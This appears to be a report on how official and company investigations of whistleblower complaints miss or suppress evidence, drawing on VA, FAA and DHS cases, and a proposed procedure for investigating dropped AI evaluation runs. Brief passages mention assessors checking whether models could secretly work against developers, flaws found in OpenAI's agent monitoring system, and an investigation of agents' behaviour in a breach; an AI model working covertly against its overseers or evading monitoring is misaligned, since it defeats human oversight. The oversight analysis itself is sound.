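In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general he had fired. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports her reasons: the IGs had not shown irreparable harm, and Trump could lawfully dismiss them again after giving 30 days' notice. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

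On June 29, 2026, the Court struck down, by six votes to three, the law that let a President remove the commission's members only for cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision strengthens the administration's position but doesn't settle the IGs' case, because the IG Act does not require cause. The 30-day wait is now more vulnerable because it keeps an IG in office against the President's wishes. The duty to give reasons doesn't have that effect, so it should be easier to defend. The Clearinghouse lists the IGs' lawsuit as ongoing.

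Trump has since filled some of the vacancies. The Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason as IG for Veterans Affairs, though Democrats objected that she had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. Trump also replaced the Education Department's acting IG, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts. The law lets him choose another IG employee as the acting head, so he did not have to give Congress the notice required to remove a confirmed IG.

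The Defense Department changed its rules for inspector general complaints in September 2025, saying it wanted faster and fairer investigations. The Project On Government Oversight objects that the new rules bar anonymous complaints and penalise "frivolous" ones. Faster decisions would help people who are wrongly accused as well as whistleblowers. But if investigators can't accept anonymous complaints, a tester who fears retaliation has to give a name before knowing whether anyone will investigate.

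## How official and company reviews leave out evidence or fail

An investigator with every power in the Inspector General Act can still write a report that misses or downplays wrongdoing. Most documented examples come from government, because the Office of Special Counsel publishes agencies' reports alongside its objections, while companies seldom publish theirs. The failures fall into seven types, and a careful reader can spot most of them from the report alone.

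### Confirming the facts but denying the danger

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, repeatedly admitted serious lapses in care while denying that they affected patients. Special Counsel Carolyn Lerner complained about this "harmless error" defence in a June letter to President Obama, *Continued Deficiencies at Department of Veterans Affairs’ Facilities* (Office of Special Counsel, 2014). Two weeks later, Lerner and Bachman counted ten such cases in their testimony to Congress, *VA Whistleblowers* (2014).

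The VA's Office of the Medical Inspector confirmed that a clinic in Fort Collins, Colorado, had told staff to make waiting times look shorter, and that nearly 3,000 veterans could not rebook cancelled appointments. It then declined to find a danger, citing a "lack of specific cases for evaluation". The investigators could have sampled those patients and checked whether anyone's health had got worse.

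In Grand Junction, Colorado, investigators confirmed high levels of Legionella, a bacterium that can cause fatal pneumonia, in a hospital's drinking water. They found no substantial danger because they had identified no "clinical consequences", which confuses danger with harm that has already happened. A developer would make the same mistake if it called a model's weak safeguards harmless because nobody had yet used the model to build a weapon.

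An agency can also deny a danger by pointing to safeguards that its staff don't always follow. An air traffic controller reported that Detroit's main airport was still using a landing procedure that officials had once paused over safety concerns. The FAA answered that it had reviewed the procedure's safety and run an education campaign for controllers and pilots. According to Government Executive's *OSC questions agencies’ findings from a pair of whistleblower investigations* (2024), OSC rejected this answer because the FAA's own reports showed staff using the procedure without the measures meant to reduce its risk. OSC had rejected a similar FAA finding about the same airport in 2020.

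Some findings of no harm are reasonable. In Little Rock, Arkansas, suction equipment was missing when staff needed it for a veteran who later died. The VA reviewed his care and found too little evidence that the missing equipment had caused his death. A finding of no danger is less credible when the report confirms a breach but describes no search for the people the breach might have affected.

According to the American Legion's *VA's Gibson*, the VA's acting secretary, Sloan Gibson, said he was "deeply disappointed", accepted OSC's recommendations and ordered a review of the medical inspector's office within 14 days. The criticism seems to have worked. In a letter about untrained emergency nurses in Phoenix, the Office of Special Counsel (2015) reported that the VA was acknowledging dangers to patients "with increasing consistency". By then, Lerner's main complaint was that the VA had disciplined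 nobody in Phoenix despite admitting the dangers.

### Narrowing the allegation

A whistleblower usually has proof of only a few examples of a problem. An investigator who checks just those examples can write an accurate report that badly understates the problem.

Two of the VA cases show how much the choice of how many records to check matters. In Brockton, Massachusetts, a psychiatrist reported that long-term residents had gone seven or eight years without a proper psychiatric evaluation. He told investigators that there were probably others and recommended checking every resident receiving mental health care, but they looked only at the three he had treated. In Montgomery, Alabama, a surgeon found six records in which a lung specialist had copied other doctors' old notes as if they were current. The medical inspector recommended checking two years of the specialist's consultations, and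 the hospital found 1,241 copied records.

The Brockton case is also a reason to interview whistleblowers, even though the investigators in that case ignored what they were told. People tend to limit a written complaint to what they can prove, and they may mention their wider suspicions only in conversation.

Reviews sometimes leave out an allegation entirely. In 2016 the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) rejected three reports on waiting times at VA clinics in Texas, according to its *OSC Finds Flaws in VA Investigations of Whistleblower Disclosures* (2016). One report did not address an allegation by Virgie Hardeman, who worked at the medical center in Temple, that the VA had marked hundreds of requests for outside care as scheduled or complete when they were not. Another confirmed improper scheduling in San Antonio and Austin but did not consider whether it had endangered patients. The VA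 promised that future investigations would cover every allegation OSC referred. The VA's inspector general had conducted all three investigations, so independence from managers does not prevent this failure. A reader can detect it by numbering the allegations in the original complaint and looking for a finding on each.

Reviews can also fail to account for evidence against their conclusions. An agent at Customs and Border Protection (CBP) alleged that officials had stopped an air unit in New Mexico from answering emergency calls on at least five occasions, contributing to four deaths. In two supplementary reports, CBP maintained that the duty officers had made each decision alone. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) found that documents and statements contradicted this, and in December 2024 it called the conclusion unreasonable. OSC (2021) had likewise rejected Department of Veterans Affairs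 findings about conduct in an operating room that contradicted eyewitness accounts. An investigator may have good reason to disbelieve a witness, but the report should give that reason.

In a 2019 case about aviation inspectors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) investigated soundly, but its later answers to the Senate appeared to leave out what it had found. A former inspector told the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (OSC) that colleagues who certified pilots lacked the required training. The FAA's audit office confirmed that 16 of 22 inspectors had not completed formal training, and that 11 of the 16 also lacked a flight instructor's certificate that the job required. Yet in April 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, the FAA assured a Senate committee that all the inspectors who took part in the board evaluating that aircraft were "fully qualified". OSC's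 *Whistleblower Reveals FAA Safety Inspectors Lacked Sufficient Training to Certify Airline Pilots* (2019) called the FAA's answers apparently misleading.

The FAA first said it remained confident in what it had told Congress, according to Roll Call's *FAA misled Congress on inspector training, federal investigator finds* (2019). It then repeated to Fortune (2019) that everyone who evaluated the 737 MAX was qualified. The whistleblower had complained about inspectors in several offices, but the FAA replied about the members of one board. Both sides could be right about the figures if that board happened to consist of trained inspectors. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) said it did not, relying on the whistleblower and on material from an investigation that was still open. The mismatch between the complaint and the reply is a warning sign, and it is easier to establish than whether the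 board's members were trained.

### Cutting findings from drafts

Supervisors review a draft before publication to remove claims that the evidence doesn't support, but they can also use the review to remove claims that embarrass someone.

In April 2022 POGO and The New York Times reported on internal documents from the office of Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security Department's inspector general. A draft report on domestic violence by the department's law enforcement officers had criticised agencies for giving offenders little or no discipline. Cuffari objected that his staff were second-guessing disciplinary decisions without knowing all the facts, and the published version left the criticism out. A second draft report used a survey in which more than 10,000 employees reported sexual harassment or misconduct at work. Senior officials wanted to remove a passage on nearly $1 million in settlements.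 The office had not published that report when the documents came out.

Cuffari's objection deserves some weight, because a new inspector general had reason to be strict. GAO found in 2021 that the same office had retracted several reports that fell short of professional standards. But GAO also found that the office had no overall system for checking quality. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether a deletion corrected a draft or protected an agency. If the disciplinary files really were incomplete, the natural response was to obtain the rest.

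Managers can also pressure investigators. According to OSC's 2015 letter, the VA tried to fire a privacy officer in Puerto Rico partly because she had cleared a whistleblower of making an unauthorised disclosure and refused to change her finding.

Readers of a final report are unlikely to notice that evidence was cut. The best clue is that the report describes work, such as a survey or a review of disciplinary files, but doesn't give the results.

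### Losing the evidence

The Secret Service lost text messages from January 5 and 6, 2021, the day before and the day of the attack on the US Capitol. On January 16, congressional committees asked agencies to preserve their records. On January 27, the Secret Service began resetting staff phones as part of a planned replacement program and left employees to back up their own data. Cuffari's office asked for messages on February 26. When it later requested messages from 24 people, the agency produced only one text exchange.

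The Secret Service denied deleting anything maliciously and pointed out that it had planned the phone replacement before the inspector general's request. No public evidence disproves that. But the plan did not justify continuing after Congress had asked for the records, and the agency could have copied the phones first.

Cuffari's office made the loss worse. In July 2021 one of his deputies told the department that the office no longer needed the messages, and the office did not ask for them again until months later. Cuffari did not tell Congress they were missing until July 2022, when there was less chance of recovering them.

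A reader can detect this failure by checking the report for the date when someone ordered staff to keep the evidence and the date when the evidence was lost. Many companies delete computer logs automatically after a fixed period. A developer that keeps logs for 90 days could lose the record of its discarded test runs without anyone deciding to destroy it.

### Passing the complaint to another office

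Erez Reuveni, a Justice Department immigration lawyer, lost his job in April 2025 after opposing his superiors' approach to deportation cases. In June he complained to the department's inspector general and to Congress that department leaders were deliberately misleading courts. He also accused Emil Bove, then a senior official and now an appeals court judge, of telling lawyers that they might need to ignore court orders. Bove denied giving any improper direction, and the department denies that it dismissed Reuveni for whistleblowing.

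In January 2026 the inspector general's office told Reuveni that it was referring his allegations to the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility. Polantz reports in *DOJ whistleblower complains to Congress that internal watchdog isn’t doing its job* that Reuveni's lawyers objected to the referral. They said the Office of Professional Responsibility has fewer than three dozen staff, compared with more than 400 at the inspector general's office, that the administration had removed its chief, and that it had shown no interest in taking the case. The inspector general's office also cited pending litigation as a reason not to investigate, and the lawyers replied that almost every investigation involves some litigation. The inspector general's office did not comment to CNN. A department spokesman called Reuveni "desperate for relevancy" and said there was no legitimate basis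 to investigate lawyers for litigating vigorously.

The lawyers' complaint doesn't mention that the Inspector General Act requires the inspector general's office to refer allegations about how the department's lawyers litigate or give legal advice. The office may therefore have had to refer much of the case. This makes the delay harder to excuse, because a required referral should take days and this one took about seven months.

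Complaints are also usually referred to another office. The DOJ OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) records 9,286 allegations and 96 new investigations in the six months to September 2025. In a proper referral, the second office has agreed in writing to investigate. A closing letter that only names the other office does not assure the complainant that it has agreed.

### Delay

Employees can wait years for a remedy even when an investigation upholds their complaint. The Homeland Security inspector general upheld 11 of the 73 retaliation cases it opened and closed between fiscal years 2018 and 2025, most of which took more than three years. The law gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 days to decide whether to take corrective action in each upheld case, but GAO found that the Secretary missed the deadline in all 11. By May 2026, five employees had obtained a decision to take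 corrective action and six were still waiting. The waits ranged from four months to more than two years.

Officials in the inspector general's office blamed complex cases and limited staff, and told GAO they had put quality ahead of speed. The office's figures support its point about staff. It closed six retaliation investigations in half a year and still had 51 open, which would take more than four years to clear at that pace (DHS OIG, 2022). But thoroughness doesn't explain why a finished report would wait two years for the Secretary's decision. Department officials said nobody was responsible for making sure the Secretary decided on time.

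Delay also makes a report harder to criticize, because the people involved move on and the agency can describe the problem as historical. OSC first referred the complaint about CBP's rescue flights in 2020 and closed it more than four years later. The Gabbard complaint took over eight months just to reach Congress. A report that omits the dates of the complaint, the first interview and the final decision may conceal a similar delay.

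### Letting the reviewed organisation control the record

An investigator who depends on the accused organisation for documents will see only what it chooses to hand over. La Opinión's *Inspector General acusa al DHS de frenar 10 investigaciones internas* (2026) describes a March 2026 letter in which Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, accused the department of withholding or delaying records in at least ten inquiries. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had cut off his office's access to a database the office had used for a decade. In one case, he wrote, the department would release information only if his office revealed details of a criminal investigation to people who might be connected with it.

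According to Senator Tammy Duckworth, the general counsel of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had reminded the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) that the Secretary may lawfully stop some audits and investigations, for example to protect national security. That power doesn't obviously justify withholding records from an inquiry the Secretary has not stopped. The OIG had also complained of delays and denials since the fall of 2021, before the present administration took office.

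An organisation can influence witnesses as well as documents. The director of a VA clinic in West Virginia used a video feed to watch investigators interview his staff, and approached one witness afterwards. The VA gave him written counselling.

Company managers may shape the record before any investigation starts. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. He said a superior then ordered the team to delete the recording and the written notes.

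Meta denied suppressing research. It accused its critics of combining a few examples to fit a false story, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. It also said that privacy laws would explain any deletion of data about children. Those laws may justify deleting a recording, but the researchers could have kept an anonymous note of what they had learned. The number of approved studies also doesn't show what the lawyers removed from them. If the researchers are right, a later investigator could read every document in Meta's files and find no sign of the incident.

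Reviews can miss evidence when the department under review chooses which records to hand over, and the report's wording often shows this. For example, "The department provided the relevant records" means that the department decided which records were relevant. A better report lists what the investigators asked for, what they obtained themselves and what they never received.

### The same signs in a developer's report

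The table uses a hypothetical report by a developer on a complaint that staff dropped the most alarming runs from a biological-risk score. Each sentence in the middle column could be true and still hide a failure.

| Failure | Sentence in the report | What a reader should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Danger denied | "The team excluded 14 runs, but this did not affect safety." | The score with the 14 runs included |
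| Allegation narrowed | "We reviewed the test named in the complaint." | The same team's other tests |
| Findings cut | "We interviewed nine staff about how they exclude runs." | What the nine said, and the earlier drafts |
| Evidence lost | "Logs from before May are no longer available." | The dates of the complaint, the order to keep logs and the deletion |
| Complaint passed on | "We referred the technical questions to the evaluation team." | The team's written answer, and whether its members dropped the runs |
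| Delay | "A newer model has since replaced this one." | The date of the complaint and the date of release |
| Record controlled | "The evaluation team supplied the relevant logs." | Read-only access to the original logs |

One such sentence is worth asking about, but it doesn't prove a cover-up. Logs do expire, and the technical team that ran a test may be the only one able to explain it.

### Unfounded complaints and unfair findings

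Investigators can also wrongly blame the accused. A tester who drops 14 runs because a server crashed may look guilty to a colleague who sees only that the most alarming results are missing. If the investigator shares the suspicion and never checks the server's records, an honest tester could lose their career.

Cuffari's office also hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate three of its senior officials, and published the firm's report around January 2021. A panel that investigates inspectors general later found no merit in the allegations against Diana Shaw and Karen Ouzts, but upheld some criticism of Jennifer Costello for "divisive words and actions", according to POGO's *DHS Watchdog Repeatedly Misled Congress, Federal Probe Finds*. The panel also found that Cuffari had committed misconduct, partly by ordering the investigation, which he disputes. All three officials were whistleblowers,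 and an unfair investigation of a whistleblower can itself be a form of retaliation.

A punishment can be unfair even when the finding behind it is accurate. The VA dismissed a food services manager in Philadelphia, who had reported poor sanitation, after accusing the manager of eating four expired sandwiches. A clinic manager in Washington state who repeatedly falsified records of counselling sessions received only a reprimand. OSC compared such cases in 2015 because each penalty looks less strange on its own. It chose the examples to make its point, so they don't show how the VA treated whistleblowers on average.

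A reader should doubt a finding of guilt if the report leaves out the accused person's answer, or if it concludes that someone acted deliberately but gives no evidence of motive.

### What a substantiation rate can show

Critics often judge an investigating office by its substantiation rate, the share of complaints it upholds. In a December 2025 Washington Examiner opinion article, *The DHS watchdog enabling corruption*, Barry Angeline and Dan McCabe wrote that the Homeland Security inspector general had upheld 11 of 3,144 retaliation complaints from fiscal year 2019 to 2025, or 0.35%. They put the rate at other federal watchdogs at 3% to 8%. POGO has since repeated the 0.35% figure without the numbers behind it. Angeline and McCabe are not neutral, since two of the 11 upheld complaints were their own and they were unhappy with how the office handled them.

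The total comes from the office's half-yearly reports and looks about right. It implies an average of 225 complaints every six months, and the DHS OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* lists 278 for the half-year to March 2020 and 188 for the half-year to March 2022. Each figure includes complaints left over from the previous period, so adding them up counts a few twice. The last part of the total is harder to check because the office had not posted its two most recent reports by the spring of 2026, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*.

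The interpretation is less sound than the arithmetic. In those two half-years the office declined 435 of 466 complaints at intake and opened 13 investigations. It explains that most of the complaints it declines do not describe retaliation in the legal sense, are already under investigation elsewhere, or belong with OSC. The office can't uphold complaints that it shouldn't investigate. GAO also counted 11 upheld cases but divided by completed investigations, which gives a rate of 15%. The two counts of 11 probably cover slightly different cases, because GAO left out those opened before fiscal year 2018.

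Angeline and McCabe also compare the office with private industry, where they put the rate at 20% to 25%. Their figure may include settlements, which make up almost all of the successful outcomes OSHA reports under Sarbanes-Oxley.

Some people see low substantiation rates as good news. In *The Stats Don't Lie*, a law firm's blog post, Simmons noted that the Defense Department had received 274 reprisal complaints, investigated a few and substantiated none. She concluded that "strong compliance programs work", but an office that failed to look for reprisals could report the same figures.

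Neither conclusion follows, because the rate depends on three unknown quantities. If *p* is the share of complaints that are valid, *d* the chance that the office upholds a valid one, and *f* the chance that it wrongly upholds an invalid one, then:

substantiation rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Very different offices can therefore report the same rate. Each of the two imaginary offices below receives 1,000 complaints and upholds 5% of them.

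| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid complaints | 50 | 400 |
| Valid complaints upheld | 45 | 48 |
| Invalid complaints upheld | 5 | 2 |
| Total upheld | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Valid complaints rejected | 5 | 352 |

Office A catches nine in ten valid complaints, while Office B catches just over one in ten. Office A also wrongs five of the people accused, compared with two at Office B. The rate doesn't show either difference.

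In a 2024 staff survey, 66% of Homeland Security employees said they could report a suspected violation without fear of reprisal, compared with 72% across the government, according to POGO's *DHS Treatment of Whistleblowers Under Investigation by GAO*. That gap is far smaller than the one Angeline and McCabe describe, though the survey is only a partial check on their account. The administration cancelled the survey in 2025.

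The most direct test is for an outside reviewer to reread a random sample of the rejected complaints. The reviewer would expect to find at most one valid complaint among 100 from Office A and about 37 among 100 from Office B. Some files would contain too little information to judge, and the reviewer should count those separately, because the complaint may have been weak or the investigator may never have asked for more.

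## How to investigate a reported testing failure

To prevent a bad release, investigators have to reach the right answer the first time, often within days. A later review of the closed files can reveal a testing failure they missed, but possibly not until years after the model's release.

### Who should investigate

An investigator has to understand a test log and be free to contradict the executives who want the release. Few people meet both requirements. The table compares seven candidates.

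| Investigator | Independence | Technical skill | Access | Speed | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house compliance staff | Low | Usually low for model tests | Wide, if managers cooperate | Days | Executives |
| Board committee | Medium | Depends on its members | Can demand anything, but sees what staff send | Days, if it meets specially | The full board or shareholders |
| Outside law firm | Medium | Low, unless it hires experts | Set by its contract | Weeks or months | Whoever hired it |
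| Ombudsman | Medium | Varies | Mostly voluntary cooperation | Days | Usually executives or the board |
| Embedded outside assessor | Medium to high | High | Deep, within agreed limits | Days, once inside | The developer, by ending the agreement |
| Regulator | High | Varies | Legal powers, which differ by place | Months | The government |
| Statutory inspector (proposed) | High, if the law protects the post | High, if well funded | Legal right to logs and staff | Days, if based at the company | Depends on the statute |

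An ombudsman hears concerns in confidence and tries to settle them informally, which suits a conflict between colleagues better than a dispute over what the logs contain. Lawyers know how to question witnesses, but they would need a technical expert to explain whether a crashed test run should count.

A board committee may be able to stop a release. In 2024 OpenAI let its board's Safety and Security Committee delay launches until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. Its chair, Zico Kolter, was a machine-learning professor, but the other three named members were a technology executive, a retired general and a corporate lawyer. A committee like this could judge an investigation but would need help carrying it out.

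A statutory inspector would work inside a developer much as an inspector general works inside an agency. The company could not dismiss the inspector, but a president might, as happened to inspectors general in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act proposes independent reviews, but these sound more like audits than the work of an official who takes complaints.

Until such an inspector exists, the best arrangement is for a board committee to be responsible for the case and an outside assessor to examine the logs. Compliance staff can receive the report and keep the file.

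### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Embedded assessors are outside experts who work within a developer for weeks or months. Koch and his co-authors recount that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on September 12, 2026, that giving them "employee-like access" was a great idea. Later that month OpenAI listed four kinds of outside assessment it would allow, including investigations of critical misalignment incidents, in which a model seriously departs from what its developer intended (Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*). In its October statement about the three dismissed researchers, OpenAI repeated that it was "committed to embedding external assessors", according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

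The agreements OpenAI signed in November are narrower than Altman's pledge. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavorable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

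*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes another restriction. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so. An assessor who heard about dropped runs from a tester would therefore need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence, such as the logs, before publishing that the runs were dropped.

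Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. For a tester with a complaint, this is the most important gap. The evaluation lab Transluce will come closest to filling it, by spending six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. However, it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

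Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose the staff they meet. The objection to choosing staff is stronger, because a developer has good reason to vet anyone who will see its secrets but no comparable reason to choose who gives evidence about its own conduct. If it rejects a team member, it could do so on security grounds stated in writing.

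Outside reviewers have also accepted very different terms on what they may publish:

- In 2025 METR reviewed the tests OpenAI had run before releasing an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI set guidelines for which ones were in scope, and a non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for approval.
- In the summer of 2026 METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI received 61 pages and the public a broad summary. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.
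- In their report on the Hugging Face breach, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked in the text.

Every investigator should insist on the right to include a statement like the one in the Hugging Face report, so that readers know whether the missing passages would have changed the result. Such a statement places almost no burden on the developer.

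### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 promises both of the bodies that a good investigation needs. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page document, while Microsoft's chief executive attended without signing (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Each company agreed to four layers of control:

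1. technical and operational controls on its models;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent board committee that hears from the internal team and the auditor and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. None of the layers deals with reports from individual employees. Unless the company gave staff a direct route to the committee, a tester's complaint would reach it only if the internal team or the auditor passed it on.

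Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. The House passed the bill, SB 315, by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither California nor New York requires annual outside audits.

The text published by the Illinois General Assembly contains rules for auditors that would suit any outside investigator. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may require on-site review and restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must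 publish it with appropriate redactions and explain those redactions as far as secrecy allows.

The audit covers the Act's ban on misleading statements, so an auditor could discover that a developer had left the most alarming runs out of a published score. But because the audit is annual, the auditor might find this months after the release, and the Act does not require auditors to take up individual complaints. They could still usefully reread a sample of the developer's complaint files each year.

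### Two existing procedures

*Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives guidance to any organisation that receives reports of wrongdoing. It is based on trust, impartiality and protection, and divides the work into receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding reports. ISO reviewed the standard in 2026 and kept it in force. The four stages provide a sensible order, but because the standard covers every kind of wrongdoing, investigating a disputed test requires additional technical steps.

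At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, an employee or contractor who conscientiously disagrees with an established agency position on a technical matter can file a "differing professional opinion" (NRC, 2015). A separate "non-concurrence" procedure covers draft positions that staff are still reviewing, according to the NRC. AI developers should copy both procedures. A tester could then attach an objection to a draft score before the safety committee relies on it, or formally challenge a score the committee had already accepted.

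An NRC panel reviews each differing opinion. For example, in *Ad Hoc Review Panel*, Leeds (2008) appointed three people in November 2008 to examine how the agency was closing a long-running reactor safety issue. The case had reached an appeal by July 2009, and the agency released the papers in June 2010, according to the file list in NRC (2010). Publishing the appeal papers is good practice, but eight months between appointing a panel and reaching an appeal is far too long when a model is about to be released. The NRC has since added a rapid resolution process and revised its time targets (NRC, 2023).

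A dissenter who loses to a panel that managers picked has little reason to accept the result. In a dispute at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) over letting an Arizona reactor run for up to 62 days with one emergency generator unavailable, managers chose three panel members and accepted one from the dissenter's side. The majority agreed with the managers, according to Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*. The vote does not prove bias, since the managers may have been right. An NRC panel can also rule against the agency, as one did for an employee who argued that inspectors had cited a Nebraska plant for breaking requirements that did not exist (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*). Still, a fairer panel would have one member from each side and a chair whom both accept.

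### An invented example, and a poor review of it

In an invented example, a developer gives a new model 250 attempts to break into a practice computer network. The developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards before release if the success rate is above 10%. The test team drops 31 attempts as technical errors and reports 20 successes in the remaining 219, or 9.1%.

While repairing the scoring server, a tester opens three of the dropped runs and finds that in each, the model had already broken in when the error occurred. She reports this ten days before the planned release. Nobody yet knows that 19 of the 31 dropped runs were successes, which brings the total to 39 successes in 250 runs, or 15.6%.

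A poor review might take an afternoon. A compliance officer asks about the three runs from the test lead, who answers truthfully that the server logged an error in each and that the team's written rule is to drop such runs. The officer checks that 20 out of 219 is 9.1% and concludes that the team followed its procedure and the model is below the limit. The officer narrowed the complaint to three runs and never asked whether the rule was sound.

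The procedure below has twelve steps and fits into the ten days. Day 0 is the day of the report.

### Receipt, conflicts and urgency (days 0 and 1)

*Receipt.* Compliance staff give the report a number, record the time and acknowledge it within one working day. The European Union's seven-day limit would use up most of the time before this release. They divide the report into numbered claims in the tester's own words:

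1. Three dropped runs had succeeded.
2. The reported score may therefore be too low.

They don't yet label it as misconduct or as a disagreement about safety, because nobody knows which it is.

*Conflict check.* Everyone who would handle the report states in writing whether they ran the test, approved its result, manage someone who did, or have a bonus that depends on the release. In the example, this excludes the test lead, the head of evaluations and the executive in charge of the launch. Owning shares can't disqualify someone, because nearly all of a developer's employees own them, but it is a good reason to include an outsider. The board committee takes the case and appoints an outside assessor to lead the technical work, with an engineer from an unrelated team to help find the files.

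*Urgency decision.* Within 24 hours the committee asks whether the report, if true, could change the release decision, and whether the company could undo the harm later. The report could change the decision, because adding the three runs the tester opened gives 23 successes in 222 runs, or 10.4%, which is over the limit. The result depends on the other 28 dropped runs, which no investigator has opened. If they were all failures, the figure would be 23 in 250, or 9.2%, which is under the limit.

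The committee therefore puts the release on hold. Staff can keep preparing for it, but nobody may make the model available until the committee has decided the case. A hold at this stage causes little disruption because the planned date is still nine days away.

### Preserving the evidence and agreeing the scope (days 0 to 2)

*Preservation.* Copying starts on day 0, before anyone tells the test team about the report. In the example the company deletes logs after 30 days and the test ended 26 days ago, so waiting a week would destroy the evidence. Someone outside the test team makes read-only copies of:

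- the logs of all 250 runs;
- the test configuration, including the instructions, tools and time limits;
- the exact version of the model;
- the scoring code, and the script that dropped the runs, with its editing history;
- work messages about which runs to exclude.

Whoever copies the files also records a hash of each one, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Saving the model version is easy to forget, but it matters because developers keep training their models, and a newer version could score differently for reasons unrelated to the complaint.

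The lead investigator writes one page setting out the questions, the tests and dates covered, and anything left out, and asks the tester to agree to it. The tester's report mentioned three runs because she had seen only those. The agreed scope covers all 250 runs and whether the same rule affected the model's other tests. It leaves out whether 10% is the right limit, which is a separate argument about the framework.

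The tester should not have a veto, because she could use it to extend the inquiry indefinitely. If she and the investigator disagree, the committee decides and keeps both versions on file. An anonymous reporter can take part through the secure inbox.

### Interviews and the second count (days 2 to 6)

The investigator interviews the tester first, then the engineer who wrote the script, and then the test lead. The test lead receives the allegation in writing beforehand and may bring an adviser. Open questions work best, because people are likely to just say yes when asked "Did you follow the rule?" For example, if the investigator asks how the team decides that a run has failed for technical reasons, the engineer might explain that the server reports an error whenever a run lasts more than two hours.

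That answer suggests that a seemingly neutral rule was removing successful runs. These runs tend to last longer because the model often goes on to copy files after breaking into the network.

*Rerunning the test.* Before anyone repeats the test, two people who did not work on it separately read the logs of the 31 dropped runs. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, calls this kind of work a confirmatory assessment, which checks how a developer ran its own test and whether its conclusion is well supported. The two people should read the logs themselves rather than use AI agents, and they can finish in a few days. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt said that the AI agents his team used to analyse the Hugging Face records often produced work that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

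This second count reveals the error. The readers agree that the model had succeeded in 19 runs before the server cut them off, and that the other 12 ended too early to tell. The score depends on how the company treats those 12.

| Treatment of the 31 dropped runs | Successes | Runs counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out all 31, as the team did | 20 | 219 | 9.1% |
| Count the 19 successes and leave out the 12 unfinished runs | 39 | 238 | 16.4% |
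| Count the 19 successes and treat the 12 as failures | 39 | 250 | 15.6% |
| Treat all 31 as successes | 51 | 250 | 20.4% |

Counting the 19 successes puts the rate at 15.6% or higher, above the 10% limit. Chance is unlikely to explain the excess, because with 250 runs the usual 95% margin of error puts the true rate between about 12% and 21%. The same calculation for the team's original figure of 9.1% gives a range of about 6% to 14%, so that figure was never strong evidence that the model was below the limit.

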